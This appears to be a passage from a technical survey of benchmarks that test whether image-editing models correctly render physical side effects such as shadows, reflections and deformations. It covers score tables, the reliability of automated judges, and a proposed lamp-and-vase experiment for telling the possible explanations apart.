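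Each instruction also comes in more explicit versions, and the most explicit one describes the expected result. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5, which had the highest overall score. The middle column shows a second judge's scores, from Qwen2.5-VL-72B, for responses to the plain instruction.

| Effect | Plain instruction, GPT-5 judging | Plain instruction, Qwen judging | Result described, GPT-5 judging |
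|---|---|---|---|
| Shadows and other light propagation | 63.0 | 55.0 | 67.3 |
| Added or removed light sources | 73.2 | 63.6 | 83.6 |
| Reflection | 68.1 | 54.3 | 69.3 |
| Refraction | 62.3 | 61.4 | 65.8 |
| Deformation | 65.5 | 45.0 | 73.8 |
| Support and other causal effects | 58.5 | 49.0 | 77.1 |
| Changes to the whole scene, such as nightfall | 74.4 | 66.1 | 84.7 |
| Local changes, such as melting | 71.5 | 60.3 | 78.2 |
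| All questions | 67.1 | 56.6 | 76.1 |

Google's Nano Banana Pro was close behind, with 66.2% on plain instructions. When the instruction described the result, GPT-Image-1.5's score for support and other causal effects rose by almost 19 points, so the model can often draw these effects but doesn't infer that they should happen. Its score rose by only 4 points for shadows and 1 for reflections. The main difficulty with those seems to be drawing the effect correctly, since the model still fails when the instruction describes it.

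An instruction that names the side effect therefore tests a different ability. *DualEraser* (2026) uses prompts which state that shadows, reflections and emitted light should disappear along with the object. That is sensible for a removal tool, but a correct result doesn't show that the model inferred those effects. Yu and Lu saw the same gap when they had editing models correct flawed mirror pictures. GPT-Image and Nano Banana each fixed 2.5% of them, but fixed 67.5% and 45.0% respectively when they first wrote an analysis of the flaw.

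*Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 58 editing systems, including the newest, on 1,000 items in October 2026. An item counts as solved only if Google's Gemini models give the edit full marks for following the instruction, preserving the rest of the picture and looking plausible. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst had the highest overall score, at 56.6%. It solved 69.0% of the 200 items about the effects of actions and events, compared with 71.0% for Nano Banana Pro and 67.0% for Nano Banana 2. Those items include chemistry and music theory as well as breaking and bending, so the scores only partly reflect performance on physical scenes.

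These percentages aren't comparable with those of Pu and colleagues, who count individual questions. If a model had an independent 67% chance of answering each question correctly, it would get all four right on only 20% of items.

*PhyEditBench* (Guo, He and colleagues, 2026) takes its reference images from real videos. Each of its 238 main items has four frames of one event, such as an object falling or a liquid pouring, and a list of things that should stay the same. The intermediate frames can show whether an editor reached a plausible final image through physically impossible steps. Most editors did better on single steps than on the whole change, and most open editors found splashes, fractures and deformations especially hard. ChronoEdit-14B, which edits by generating a short video, had the highest overall score. A real final frame is a weaker reference for a shattering glass than for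 a falling ball, because the glass can break in many correct ways.

Another 35 items state a rule that contradicts ordinary physics. These items are good for detecting imitation, because an editor that copies the usual outcome gets them wrong. None of the editors handled them reliably.

### How far to trust the judge

Changing the judge lowered GPT-Image-1.5's deformation score by 20 points on the same pictures. The two judges ranked the editors similarly overall, so their scores are better for comparing editors than for estimating how often an editor is right. Pu and colleagues also found that marking the relevant region brought a judge's scores closer to human preferences.

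Guo and colleagues used GPT-4o as a judge and compared its rankings with people's. For physical plausibility, Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 to 1, reached 0.56 on final frames. If there were no ties, GPT-4o and the people put 78% of pairs in the same order. Agreement was lower for image quality, where errors are often small. Yu and Lu report that Qwen, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed almost perfectly on 500 of their pictures, but the models would also agree if they all missed the same faint error.

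### When preserving the picture conflicts with changing it

People usually want an editing model to leave most of a photograph alone, so developers train for that and benchmarks reward it. The same training can teach the model to leave an object's shadow behind. A leftover shadow therefore doesn't show that the model fails to connect the shadow with the object.

The usual measures of preservation can score a correct edit below an incorrect one. Suppose a mask covers a vase but not its shadow, which makes 5% of the remaining pixels darker by 80 grey levels out of 255. An editor that removes both perfectly has a PSNR of 23 dB outside the mask, while one that leaves the shadow and changes nothing else outside the mask gets a perfect score.

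Pu and colleagues saw a similar conflict when they fine-tuned the open editor FLUX.1 Kontext on 400,000 examples made from real videos. PSNR outside the edited area rose from 24.6 to 32.1 dB, but the share of correct answers fell from 48.9% to 47.0%. For changes to the whole scene, PSNR rose from 12.5 to 40.2 dB, which corresponds to a typical error of 1% of the brightness range. Changing a street from day to night would alter the picture far more than that, so the model probably left many of these pictures almost untouched. It still scored 44.6% on them. Scoring the unedited photographs would show how many questions an editor can get right without changing anything.

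*BeyondMasks* (Ekin, Sanli et al., 2026) tests whether models that remove an object from a video also remove its effects on the scene. It uses 180 pairs of videos, with and without the object. Half are real scenes filmed from a tripod, and the video model Veo 3 generated the rest by adding an object to a clean scene. The masks deliberately leave out shadows and reflections, and a few control scenes have no visible side effects. Gemini 3.1 compares each result with the clean video and gives separate scores for removing the object and removing its effects.

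EffectErase, the best method on both counts, scored 4.02 for removing objects and 3.16 for removing their effects. DiffuEraser had the highest PSNR but scored only 2.63 for effects. Averaged over the six best methods, translucent objects scored highest for effects, at 2.70, followed by shadows at 2.52 and reflections at 2.45. Steam scored lowest, at 2.03, just below physical traces such as footprints and ripples, at 2.14. The scores for effects correlated at 0.73 with average human ratings, compared with 0.79 between human raters.

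Some methods aren't designed to remove shadows. *DORS* (2026) attributes its leftover shadows and reflections to its design, which aims to keep similar objects nearby from confusing the model and doesn't deal with light. Other pipelines may copy the original pixels back everywhere outside the mask, so a shadow there would remain regardless of what the model had learned about physics. The tester should check for this before running the probe.

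### Tests of amount

*Equal Dose, Different Coverage* (Liu, 2026) tests whether image-editing models get amounts right, using an imaginary airbrush that sprays paint at a steady rate. Spraying one unit per second for nine seconds deposits as much paint as spraying nine units per second for one second, so both instructions should produce the same spot. With Chinese prompts, a small version of FLUX.2 covered about 4 percentage points more of the canvas for the nine-second spray than for the one-second spray.

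Two spots of equal size can both be the wrong size, so Liu also gave instructions that fixed the correct size. If 36 units cover half the canvas, 9 units should cover 12.5% and 27 units 37.5%. When the instructions described only the rate and duration, tripling the dose should have changed the coverage by 25 percentage points, but it changed it by less than half a point in all three models tested. Stating the target percentage raised the change to at most 5 points. But switching between "small" and "large" at the same dose changed the coverage by 32 to 50 points in the FLUX models, so they evidently respond to size words but hardly at all to the arithmetic.

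Liu could make the two instructions agree exactly by giving both the same encoded prompt. With English prompts, the average distance from the target was still 13.4 points in the small FLUX model. A model that drew the same spot every time could reach an average distance of 12.5. These tests used 8 to 12 layouts and fairly small models, so the results may not apply to the leading editors. They are still good evidence that consistency and accuracy need separate scores.

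Numerical solvers also give exact answers. In *Image Editing Models are Numerical Simulators*, Mizrahi (2026) drew physical problems as coloured maps and fine-tuned FLUX.2 separately for each equation to draw the solutions. The results show what an editor can learn from solver outputs, not what it had learned from photographs before fine-tuning.

The setup is still useful for building perturbation probes with known answers. In the equation for steady states such as heat flow, doubling the source term should exactly double the solution. In the fluid problem, density cancels out, so changing it while keeping the viscosity fixed should change nothing and can serve as a placebo edit. Compression limits the precision, causing errors of up to about 2% in the starting maps for another equation.

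### A design that separates the explanations

Suppose a lamp stands on the floor of a dark room, 2 m from a wall. A vase 0.5 m tall stands between them on a red mark, 1 m from the wall. The low light throws its shadow up the wall, which is unusual in photographs. If D is the lamp's distance from the wall and x is the vase's, the top of the shadow is at

$$\text{height} = \frac{0.5\,D}{D - x}$$

This gives 1.00 m. If the vase moves to a blue mark 0.5 m from the wall, the top of the shadow should drop to 0.67 m.

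An identical vase stands on the other side of the room, with its own red and blue marks. A cabinet blocks the lamp there, so this vase casts no shadow of its own and moving it should leave the wall unchanged. The tester photographs the room with the vases on each mark to get reference pictures, then gives the editor the starting photograph and one of these instructions:

- **Plain:** "Move the left vase from the red mark to the blue mark."
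- **Permissive:** the same, followed by "Change anything else that needs to change."
- **Explicit:** the same as the plain one, followed by "Its shadow on the wall should change to match."

The plain and permissive instructions mention neither the light nor the shadow. The tester also uses both instructions for the shaded vase and includes a null edit, "Keep the picture as it is." The tester needs to run each instruction with many seeds and repeat the whole set in several rooms.

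| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The shadow drops to 0.67 m with the plain instruction, and the shaded vase gets no shadow | The editor follows the light in this scene |
| The shadow stays at 1.00 m with the plain instruction but drops to 0.67 m with the permissive one | The editor was preserving the picture |
| The shadow drops to 0.67 m only with the explicit instruction | The editor can draw the effect but doesn't infer it |
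| The shadow on the wall disappears and a short one appears on the floor | The editor draws the shadow that vases usually have |
| The shaded vase also gets a shadow | The editor adds a shadow to anything it moves |
| The shadow stays at 1.00 m with every instruction | The editor can't draw the effect, or preserves the picture too strongly |

Generating the room from a text description could help explain the last result. If the same model then draws the shadows on the wall correctly, preservation is the more likely cause.

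A simple program can measure the shadow by finding its top edge, so this step doesn't need an automatic judge. If the wall appears at 300 pixels per metre, the correct edit lowers that edge by 100 pixels. Copies of the photograph with shadows painted at 0.67, 0.80 and 1.00 m can be used to check the program and to test whether a vision-language judge notices an error of 13 cm.

If the test is repeated with a ceiling lamp, the usual short shadow on the floor is correct. An editor that passes this version but fails with the floor lamp is probably relying on common pairings.

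Moving the floor lamp guards against a subtler shortcut, in which the editor always makes the shadow a third shorter. That would pass with the lamp 2 m from the wall. With the lamp at 3 m, the shadow should shrink from 0.75 m to 0.60 m, but the shortcut would shrink it to 0.50 m.
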